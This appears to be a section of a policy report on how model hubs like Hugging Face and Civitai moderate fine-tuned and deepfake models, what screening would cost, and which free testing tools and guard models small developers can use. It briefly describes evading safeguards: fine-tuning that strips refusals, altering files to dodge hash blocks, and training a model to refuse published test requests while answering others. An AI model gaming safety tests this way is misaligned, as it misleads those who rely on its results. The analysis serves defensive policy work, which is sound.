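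The notice might also make A panic and delete the model, leaving reposted copies online with nobody maintaining them. C's student might have left the university by the time a checkpoint became popular, and D wouldn't reply at all. In those cases, only the site hosting the file could still add a warning or take it down.

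## What can model hubs be asked to do?

Model hubs appeal to regulators because there are few large ones, they already count each model's downloads, and they can act when an uploader is gone or won't reply. It is less clear that hubs can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied how Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and the image-model site Civitai dealt with troublesome models. They point out that a hub can judge a model by its maker's intentions, by what people have done with it, or by what it could do. The model card often reveals the maker's intentions. Judging a model's actual or possible uses takes much more work, because someone has to follow events outside the hub or test the model.

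### What a hub controls

When A uploads the model, A writes a model card, which has a field for naming the base model. The hub uses this field to link A's model to the base model. It could then tell A about a newly discovered fault in the base model, or show visitors how the two models compare. Uploaders can leave the field blank, but most makers of image models seem to fill it in. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 23,947 image models that offered things hubs prohibit or restrict, and found that 92% disclosed their base model. A hub could make the field compulsory with almost no effort.

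The hub also decides how easily people can find and use the model. It can leave the model out of search results, switch off the box that lets visitors try it, or put it behind a gate, where users typically have to accept a licence and give their contact details. Gorwa and Veale suspect that this is partly "friction theatre", since hubs don't verify the details. A stricter gate admits only people on an approved list, as Meta's did when it released Llama 2 through Hugging Face. Somebody has to check the applications, though, which A is unlikely to do for a pirate story.

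Hubs already run some automated scans. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says Hugging Face works with the company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and shows users the results before they download anything. These scans protect the user's computer but don't check whether the model refuses harmful requests.

A hub that runs models on its own machines can also filter their inputs and outputs. It can't rely on uploaders to do this. Of the 1,141 complete image models that Wang and colleagues found, only 45 included a widely available safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

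### How the rules differ

Hugging Face had no detailed content policy when the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022. Kilcher had fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's notoriously hateful politics board, then let it post over 30,000 messages there. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and no demonstration box. Staff later blocked all access because they couldn't find a way to limit it to researchers.

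Hugging Face now has a long list of prohibited content. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, has a copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy* dated April 2025. That version bans all sexual content involving minors and lets the company remove files or suspend accounts. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that a model could produce child abuse or pro-terror material, although ConductAtlas' heading suggests that this duty applies to Australian users. Someone who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body.

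Reporting a model opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. That works well for a technical fault, but someone who finds a pornographic model of herself may not want to describe it in public. She can email Hugging Face instead.

The prohibited categories that Gorwa and Veale reproduced from the 2023 policy don't clearly cover a model that merely refuses less than its parent. This may be why uncensored text models like D's can appear openly among the most popular on the site.

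Civitai had looser rules than Hugging Face on models of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) explains that Civitai restricted the images shown on its site but, unlike Hugging Face, didn't explicitly ban models of identifiable people who hadn't consented. Users could therefore download a model of an actress and generate images at home that the site didn't allow. The study found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake model variants, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total, and 96% of the models depicted women.

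Of the eight hubs that Wang and colleagues studied, seven restrict deepfakes of real people, but only three of those seven restrict realistic sexual images in general. The eighth, CivArchive, which indexes copies of models from other sites, publishes no content policy.

### What happened when payment companies intervened

In April 2025 Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and stopped users from earning money with content that showed real people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the changes to pressure from payment companies. A month later, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had lost its card processor anyway and would suspend card payments from 23 May.

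On 22 May, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing every model of a real person, including those that made only innocent pictures. Civitai said it had to do this to continue talks with new payment partners. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users rushed to save the models by organising on Discord, a chat service, and reuploading them to Hugging Face. Others moved to the site Tensor.Art, which restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July, also under pressure from payment companies.

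Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent, but enforcement was slow. In July, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that a model for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance had been online for almost five months. After the journalists sent the company a list of links, it removed only some of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Civitai's written rule was less strict, but it removed models much more thoroughly when faced with losing its income.

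Some estimates of the remaining problem are crude. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on the two sites by searching for words associated with abusive images, but those words included "realistic" and "girl", which also appear in the descriptions of harmless models.

### Do removed models simply move?

Wang and colleagues found that 997 of the 8,318 models they identified on CivArchive, or 12%, had disappeared from Civitai. They also found a burst of copying on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, and describe it as a mass migration. But the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so people seem to have been making backup copies more than leaving.

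Their definition of "harmful" is broad. It includes models of copyrighted cartoon characters, which are part of the 38% they classed as infringing intellectual property. The figures are therefore better evidence of how models spread than of how many dangerous ones exist.

CivArchive depends on Hugging Face for much of its storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, or project folders, which belonged to 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no model card or an empty one, so a search of descriptions would have missed them. Hugging Face could still disrupt a good part of this archive by reviewing the accounts, which would take one employee about eleven weeks at an hour per account.

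Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes of models they have removed. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and identical files have identical hashes. If Civitai published the hash of a banned model, Hugging Face could automatically block exact copies. This would work against people who copy thousands of files without altering them, but D could evade the block by changing a single number in the file, and ordinary users would evade it unintentionally when they compressed a model. A shared list would also spread mistakes, because a model that one hub had wrongly banned could be removed from all of them.

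Nobody has measured how much these removals reduced the number of abusive images. Some people probably gave up when a clearly labelled model disappeared from a popular site. But Transformer found a public tool that made the archived copies easy to search for, so finding a removed model may have taken little extra effort.

### What a hub has to do by law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hub is liable for a user's illegal file only if it knows about the file and fails to remove it quickly. A complaint counts as knowledge only if it is specific enough for a diligent company to recognise that the file is illegal. Gorwa and Veale explain that courts don't expect a host to carry out a detailed legal or factual investigation of every upload.

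Suppose a woman sends Hugging Face a link to a model whose card offers nude pictures of her. An employee can see the problem within a minute, and the company risks liability if it does nothing. But the employee would have to run A's model to check a complaint that it answers 45 of 100 harmful requests. Even if the complaint is right, a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than it used to isn't usually illegal. The act therefore does little about accidental damage to safeguards.

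The EU's new ban on sexual-deepfake systems may make it easier to show that some image models are illegal. For harder cases, Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs publish "evidence packs", standard forms listing the proof to send with a complaint. For A's model, a pack might list the test requests, the settings, and the answers from both the original and fine-tuned versions. The hub could then repeat the test instead of designing one.

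The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store. A law that made Hugging Face search every upload for illegal models would probably conflict with this. Hubs may screen uploads voluntarily, and don't lose their protection just because they do.

Hugging Face probably falls below the act's threshold of 45 million EU users for the strictest duties. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) gives the company just over 18 million users in total. But people can visit without an account, so the two figures aren't quite comparable.

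American law protects hubs more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Act generally shields a website from liability for what its users post, even after someone complains. The main exceptions are federal crimes and intellectual property. Copyright owners can send takedown notices, and hubs sometimes remove too much in response. In 2020 GitHub took down a popular tool for saving YouTube videos after a complaint from the record industry, then restored it after getting legal advice. It also set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest such complaints.

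Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required many American platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This duty may not cover models that can generate these images, because a model is not an image. In July 2025, Transformer noted that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for generating such images.

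### What screening would cost

A hub could test language models itself. At the prices used earlier, putting 440 harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter model and grading the answers costs about $3.40. The time needed to download and load the model brings the estimate to about $4. Hugging Face gains about 2,500 models a day, so testing all of them would cost $10,000 a day.

The table compares this with testing only the more popular ones. It assumes that downloads will be spread across new models as they are across existing ones, where 14.4% of models have at least 200 downloads and 1.5% get nearly all downloads. It also assumes that the test flags one model in ten, and that an employee costing $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each flagged model.

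| New models tested | Models a day | Automated tests, per year | Human review, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,500 | $3.65 million | $2.28 million |
| Those that reach 200 downloads | 360 | $526,000 | $329,000 |
| The most downloaded 1.5% | about 38 | $55,000 | $34,000 |

Testing the 3.2 million models already on the site would cost another $12.8 million, compared with $176,000 for the 44,000 most popular.

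These figures are rough. Many uploads are image generators or search tools that need a different test or none, and a hub could skip exact copies. But larger models cost more to run, and the hub would have to repeat the test whenever an uploader replaced the files.

Waiting for 200 downloads before testing a model looks like the best compromise. The hub can't know on the first day which models will end up in the top 1.5%, but it can start a test automatically when a model's download count reaches 200. If a video made A's model popular, the test could run that evening. But up to 199 people would already have downloaded an untested model.

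Reading model cards is far cheaper than running models. If a card contains 2,000 tokens and Claude Opus 4.7 writes a short verdict, each check costs just over one cent, and checking every new upload would cost about $31 a day. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 sort image models from their cards. About 88% of the harmful labels it assigned matched those of human experts, and it found 94% of the harmful labels the experts had assigned.

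That test makes the method look better than it would on a whole hub, because the researchers had already searched for suspicious keywords, and the classifier labeled 83% of the remaining models harmful. Such models are much rarer on a whole hub, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. The method also can't find accidental damage. A's card would truthfully describe a model for interactive fiction and wouldn't mention lost refusals.

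None of these checks would cover B's privately hosted assistant, so they can complement a duty on companies that sell fine-tuned models but can't replace it.

### What should happen after a failed test?

Hugging Face could first tell A in a private message that the model answers 45 of 100 harmful requests, while its parent answers 6. A would be more likely to read this than official guidance. The hub could include a link to a repair method and give A two weeks to provide a new version or an explanation before publishing the result on the model card.

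Deleting every model that fails a safety test would be a mistake. C might publish a deliberately misaligned checkpoint so that other researchers can study how misalignment arises. The checkpoint would fail almost any safety test, but removing it would make the experiment harder to reproduce. Adding a warning or restricting access would be more sensible. GPT-4chan posed a similar problem, because a model that writes hate speech can also help researchers build tools to detect it.

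Publishing successful results has risks too. A model that refused all 440 requests might still answer up to about 0.7% of similar ones. A startup choosing a base for a health assistant could see a green "safe" badge and skip its own test. Someone like D could also train a model to refuse the published test requests and answer everything else. The hub should therefore show the name, date and score of the test instead of a badge, and keep some of the requests secret.

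Asking hubs to do more would also give private companies more power over what people can publish. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) let the company remove anything at its sole discretion if it has a concern. Gorwa and Veale describe how in 2023 it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, citing a licence that banned political activities. Such a model could be used for satire that many countries protect. GitHub seems to have refused to remove similar tools worldwide when the Chinese authorities asked. Hugging Face initially hid details of the request to remove the singing model, and released some only after journalists reported on the researchers' findings.

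A law that gives hubs safety duties should also require them to give reasons for removals and allow appeals. The EU's platform law already requires some of this. These protections will matter more if Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, which The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) projects for the first half of 2027. Nvidia would then own the main public source of models while selling chips to many of the companies that make them. It could easily afford to test every upload, and it has promised to keep the site open and compatible with rival chips, but an uploader who thinks a removal was unfair should still be able to appeal to somebody outside the company.

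## Can shared public tools bring the cost within reach?

B's health assistant runs on private servers, so no hub will test it. But B can download testing software, collections of test requests and guard models for free. Governments or large technology companies paid for many of these. They replace nearly everything B would otherwise buy, but save much less of the staff time, which made up almost all of B's $4,097 testing budget.

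### Testing software

A test harness is a program that sends requests to a model, collects and grades the answers, and keeps a record. The UK AI Security Institute offers one, *Inspect*, for free. The user supplies a table of requests with grading instructions, then chooses how to prompt the model and score the answers. Inspect can test commercial models as well as a model on B's own server, and its viewer shows B each answer beside its grade.

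Inspect's developers released ten new versions in September alone, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), which also lists more than 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains those tests. The latest release of the tests was on 23 November, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

Frequent updates can cause trouble too. The team then maintaining the tests reported in a 2025 funding appeal, Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, that some tests crashed because of errors and others failed unnoticed. Changes in other software had stopped some tests from working and could alter the results of others. B should therefore record the version it uses and keep to it when comparing one month's model with the next.

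Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a harness for people who prefer a web interface to typing commands. Its *Moonshot* (2023) also describes reports with charts, which B could keep as evidence of its tests. Moonshot is still in beta, meaning its developers consider it unfinished, but they changed its code as recently as February 2026. The foundation now offers it with written guidance from IMDA, the government agency that owns the foundation.

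That guidance, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), recommends at least 30 to 50 requests for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, so B's 480 health requests are plenty. But it sets no pass mark, because a medical product needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service.

It is hard to tell how many small developers use these tools. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* lists 115.5 million downloads of Inspect, including 3.7 million in the latest 30 days, but the count includes automated downloads. The most downloaded version in the latest quarter dated from April, which suggests that many of the downloads came from systems repeatedly fetching the same old file.

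### Standard tests and human judgement

AILuminate is a family of safety tests from MLCommons, a non-profit that relies on sponsors. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that AILuminate has 59,624 test prompts in 12 hazard categories and that MLCommons has tested 109 models. The basic safety test is available in English, French and Chinese. B already had 770 free requests from two public lists, so AILuminate wouldn't save B much money, but it would give B broader coverage and let it compare its results with other models'.

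A good result covers less than a customer might think. According to MLCommons, the general test uses one request and one answer at a time. It would miss a conversation in which a user with an eating disorder gradually coaxes bad advice out of B's assistant over ten messages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate in normal use, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

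Automated grading can also differ from what people would decide. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from eight countries and the EU used Moonshot to test two open-weight models in ten languages, with prompts that included 400 from AILuminate. A judge model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked its grades.

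The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. In four languages, including English, they disagreed on no more than 5%. These figures are approximate because they come from a single run with few reviewers. They disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The judge often accepted such answers, which makes a model look safer than it is. If B sells its assistant in Japan, it will need someone who reads Japanese to check many of the grades.

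Most other languages have no standard safety test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

### Free guard models

B could use a guard model to grade test answers and to screen live conversations. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are all free to download.

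The guard models' accuracy depends heavily on the test. The table combines results from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), *OpenGuardrails* (2025) and *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The first two columns of figures show average scores out of 100 across many languages. The last two show the share of rule-breaking requests that each model caught. A dash marks a missing result.

| Guard model | *YuFeng-XGuard* average | *OpenGuardrails* average | *BabelSafe*: plain requests | *BabelSafe*: disguised requests |
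|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 63.3 | 41.7 | 30% | 16% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 86.0 | 55.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 79.6 | 85.0 | 40% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 84.7 | – | 94% | 72% |

All three papers introduce rival guard models, so their authors had some incentive to find tests that existing models did badly on. Still, a buyer would pick ShieldGemma based on the first column alone and Qwen3Guard based on the second.

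Scores vary partly by language. On the test in *OpenGuardrails*, the free guard model WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Scores also vary by subject. *PGuard* (2026) compared guard models on requests that include images, and Llama Guard 4 scored from 0.13 to 0.78 out of 1 across eight benchmarks.

For a harder test, Zhao and colleagues wrote requests that would break rules from 17 laws and policy documents, then disguised the requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries. gpt-oss-safeguard did far better than Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, partly because it accepts a written policy and the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each request. The other two could use only their built-in categories. OpenAI's moderation service, which also uses fixed categories, caught only about 1% of the requests even when they were undisguised.

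Even when given the rule, gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 44% of rule-breaking answers. It also flagged 27% of the harmless requests that the researchers had written to resemble the plain harmful ones. B's users would send fewer such requests, but a parent's question about accidental poisoning would be one.

Suppose a guard model catches 72% of seriously harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, at the earlier rate of one harmful request in 2,000, it would catch 360 of the 500 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. B shouldn't block every flagged message automatically, but could first send them to a slower, more careful check.

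*AprielGuard* (2025) points out that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so B has to write one. OpenAI's *Teen safety policies gpt-oss-safeguard* offers some ready-made rules that developers can adapt or translate, but B would still have to decide what its assistant may tell a 15-year-old about dieting. Reserving an H100 all year to run a guard model would cost about $24,700, more than the $14,000 for B's first year of monthly benchmark tests, although a small guard could share the chip that runs the assistant.

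ROOST, a non-profit that started in 2025 with $28 million, gathers tools like these in one place. In 2026 it added small guard models from Mistral and Musubi, and the Canadian institute Mila's detector for conversations about suicide, which suits B well. It also maintains Coop, a free child-safety system for platforms, and Osprey, which searches for abuse and handles more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky. Osprey is meant for sites with far more traffic than B has. A five-person company might take longer to install it than to read its own flagged conversations in a spreadsheet.

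None of this does much for A, since anyone who downloads the storytelling model can leave the guard out.

### A free set-up for B

B can install Inspect with one command and start a test with another. The ready-made tests need about 35 GB of disk space, and most need little memory beyond what the model uses. B loads the original and fine-tuned models on a rented chip, puts the two public lists into a table, and tries ten requests to check that everything works.

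B then writes its 480 health requests and a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, and has Inspect collect and grade 12,500 answers. Someone reads 500 of the answers to check the guard's grades, looks into the failures, and writes a short report that includes the model and software versions. The saved logs show what B did.

The table compares this with the earlier budget, at $100 an hour. The hours are guesses.

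| Task | Earlier budget | With free tools |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up software and grading rules | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| Writing health requests | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Reading 500 answers | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Looking into failures and writing up | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Computing and grading | $97 | $8 |
| Total cost | $4,097 | $3,508 |

B saves $589, or about a seventh. If it repeats the test monthly, it saves roughly $1,600 of the $14,000 it would spend on testing in the first year. The free guard saves less than $100 a test compared with Claude Opus 4.7, so B should use whichever better matches its staff's judgments on a sample of answers.

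A coding agent could probably do most of the set-up, and Inspect's developers publish a documentation index for such agents. An agent could also draft health requests, but somebody at B still has to decide which mistakes would hurt its users most.

According to IMDA, CREX, a startup whose product estimates hotels' carbon emissions, didn't know where to begin identifying risks. It needed advice from someone experienced more than it needed another benchmark. With guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, it decided that its main worry was incorrect emissions figures, followed by people manipulating the system and leaks of customers' data.

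A public body could save companies like B more by paying for a good set of health requests. Writing 2,000 of them at two minutes each would cost about $6,700. Having a doctor spend five minutes on each, at $300 an hour, would add $50,000. If each health startup that used the set avoided $1,200 of its own work, the total savings would exceed the cost once 48 startups had used it. The startups would also get better requests than most could write alone.

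The set would need regular updates because medicines and scams change. To stop companies from training on the test, the public body could publish half the set for practice and keep the rest for tests it runs itself.

### Public computing, sandboxes and testing facilities

Free computing would hardly help B, because computing is only $8 of its $3,508 cost. It would help C, the university lab, much more, because checking its virology model for dangerous abilities might require agent tests that cost thousands of dollars a run. Publicly funded supercomputers already serve universities, but C would still need specialists to design the tests.

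A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one for AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that the Digital Omnibus postponed the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027. Small companies can generally take part for free. Those that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith are safe from fines under the Act, but they remain liable for injuries.

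A sandbox would help B more with legal advice than with testing. B's most expensive legal question is whether its assistant counts as high-risk, and a regulator could help it settle that before it spent €193,000 or more on a quality management system. But close supervision takes officials' time, so a sandbox can admit only a limited number of companies, and B retrains its model every month. A would have no use for a sandbox because it has hardly any duties under the Act.

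The EU also helps fund testing facilities where companies can try AI products in realistic settings, including health care. These could be more useful to B than free software if they gave it access to doctors, since B would otherwise pay $7,500 for one doctor's review. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox offers something similar for ordinary business software by pairing companies that use AI with specialist testing firms. More than 30 companies took part in the pilot, which is encouraging, but a scheme of that size couldn't handle even a small fraction of the models uploaded in a day.

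### Who should pay for the tools?

Shared tools cost little to maintain compared with what they're worth, yet funding has been precarious. Arcadia Impact had a £53,000 British government contract for Inspect Evals from September to November 2025. It had asked for enough to double its capacity to three full-time staff, but received enough for 1.2. British and American government testers were using the software at the time. Individual grant-makers filled the gap with $50,000. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, another contributor asked for $10,000 to continue for one more month.

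Technology companies pay for much of the rest. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* names OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox as ROOST's founders. Their money has produced useful tools, but they could stop giving it at any time. People from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic also sit on the working group behind AILuminate, which rates models like theirs. They bring expertise that MLCommons would struggle to find elsewhere, though it would be better if companies didn't help write the tests for their own models.

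A levy would make base-model developers pay a fixed share of what they spend on training. Training a model at California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $390 million at the rental rate used here, so a levy of 0.1% would raise $390,000. Three full-time staff for Inspect Evals would cost about £360,000 ($480,000) a year. The levy on two such models a year would cover the team and five sets of requests like the health one. The same levy on the 8-billion-parameter model would raise less than $3,000, which is hardly worth collecting, so small developers could be exempt.

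The argument for a levy is that developers profit when others build on their models, while fine-tuners and the public bear much of the burden of fragile safeguards. A levy also doesn't depend on developers choosing to give. In 2025, Britain replaced gambling operators' voluntary donations towards research, prevention and treatment with a compulsory levy.

But a levy is hard to collect from a foreign developer that gives its weights away, and Alibaba's Qwen has more derivatives than any other family. American companies would pay for tests that mostly served users of Chinese models. Developers would also have to report their training costs honestly, and might expect a say in the tests they paid for. An independent body would have to hold the money and choose the projects.

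Ordinary public funding is a better way to start than a levy. Half a million dollars a year is a small sum for a government, and a multi-year grant avoids a new tax and disputes over who owes what. A levy would be worth the trouble if governments wanted to pay for something much bigger, such as a doctor's review for every small company that sells health advice.
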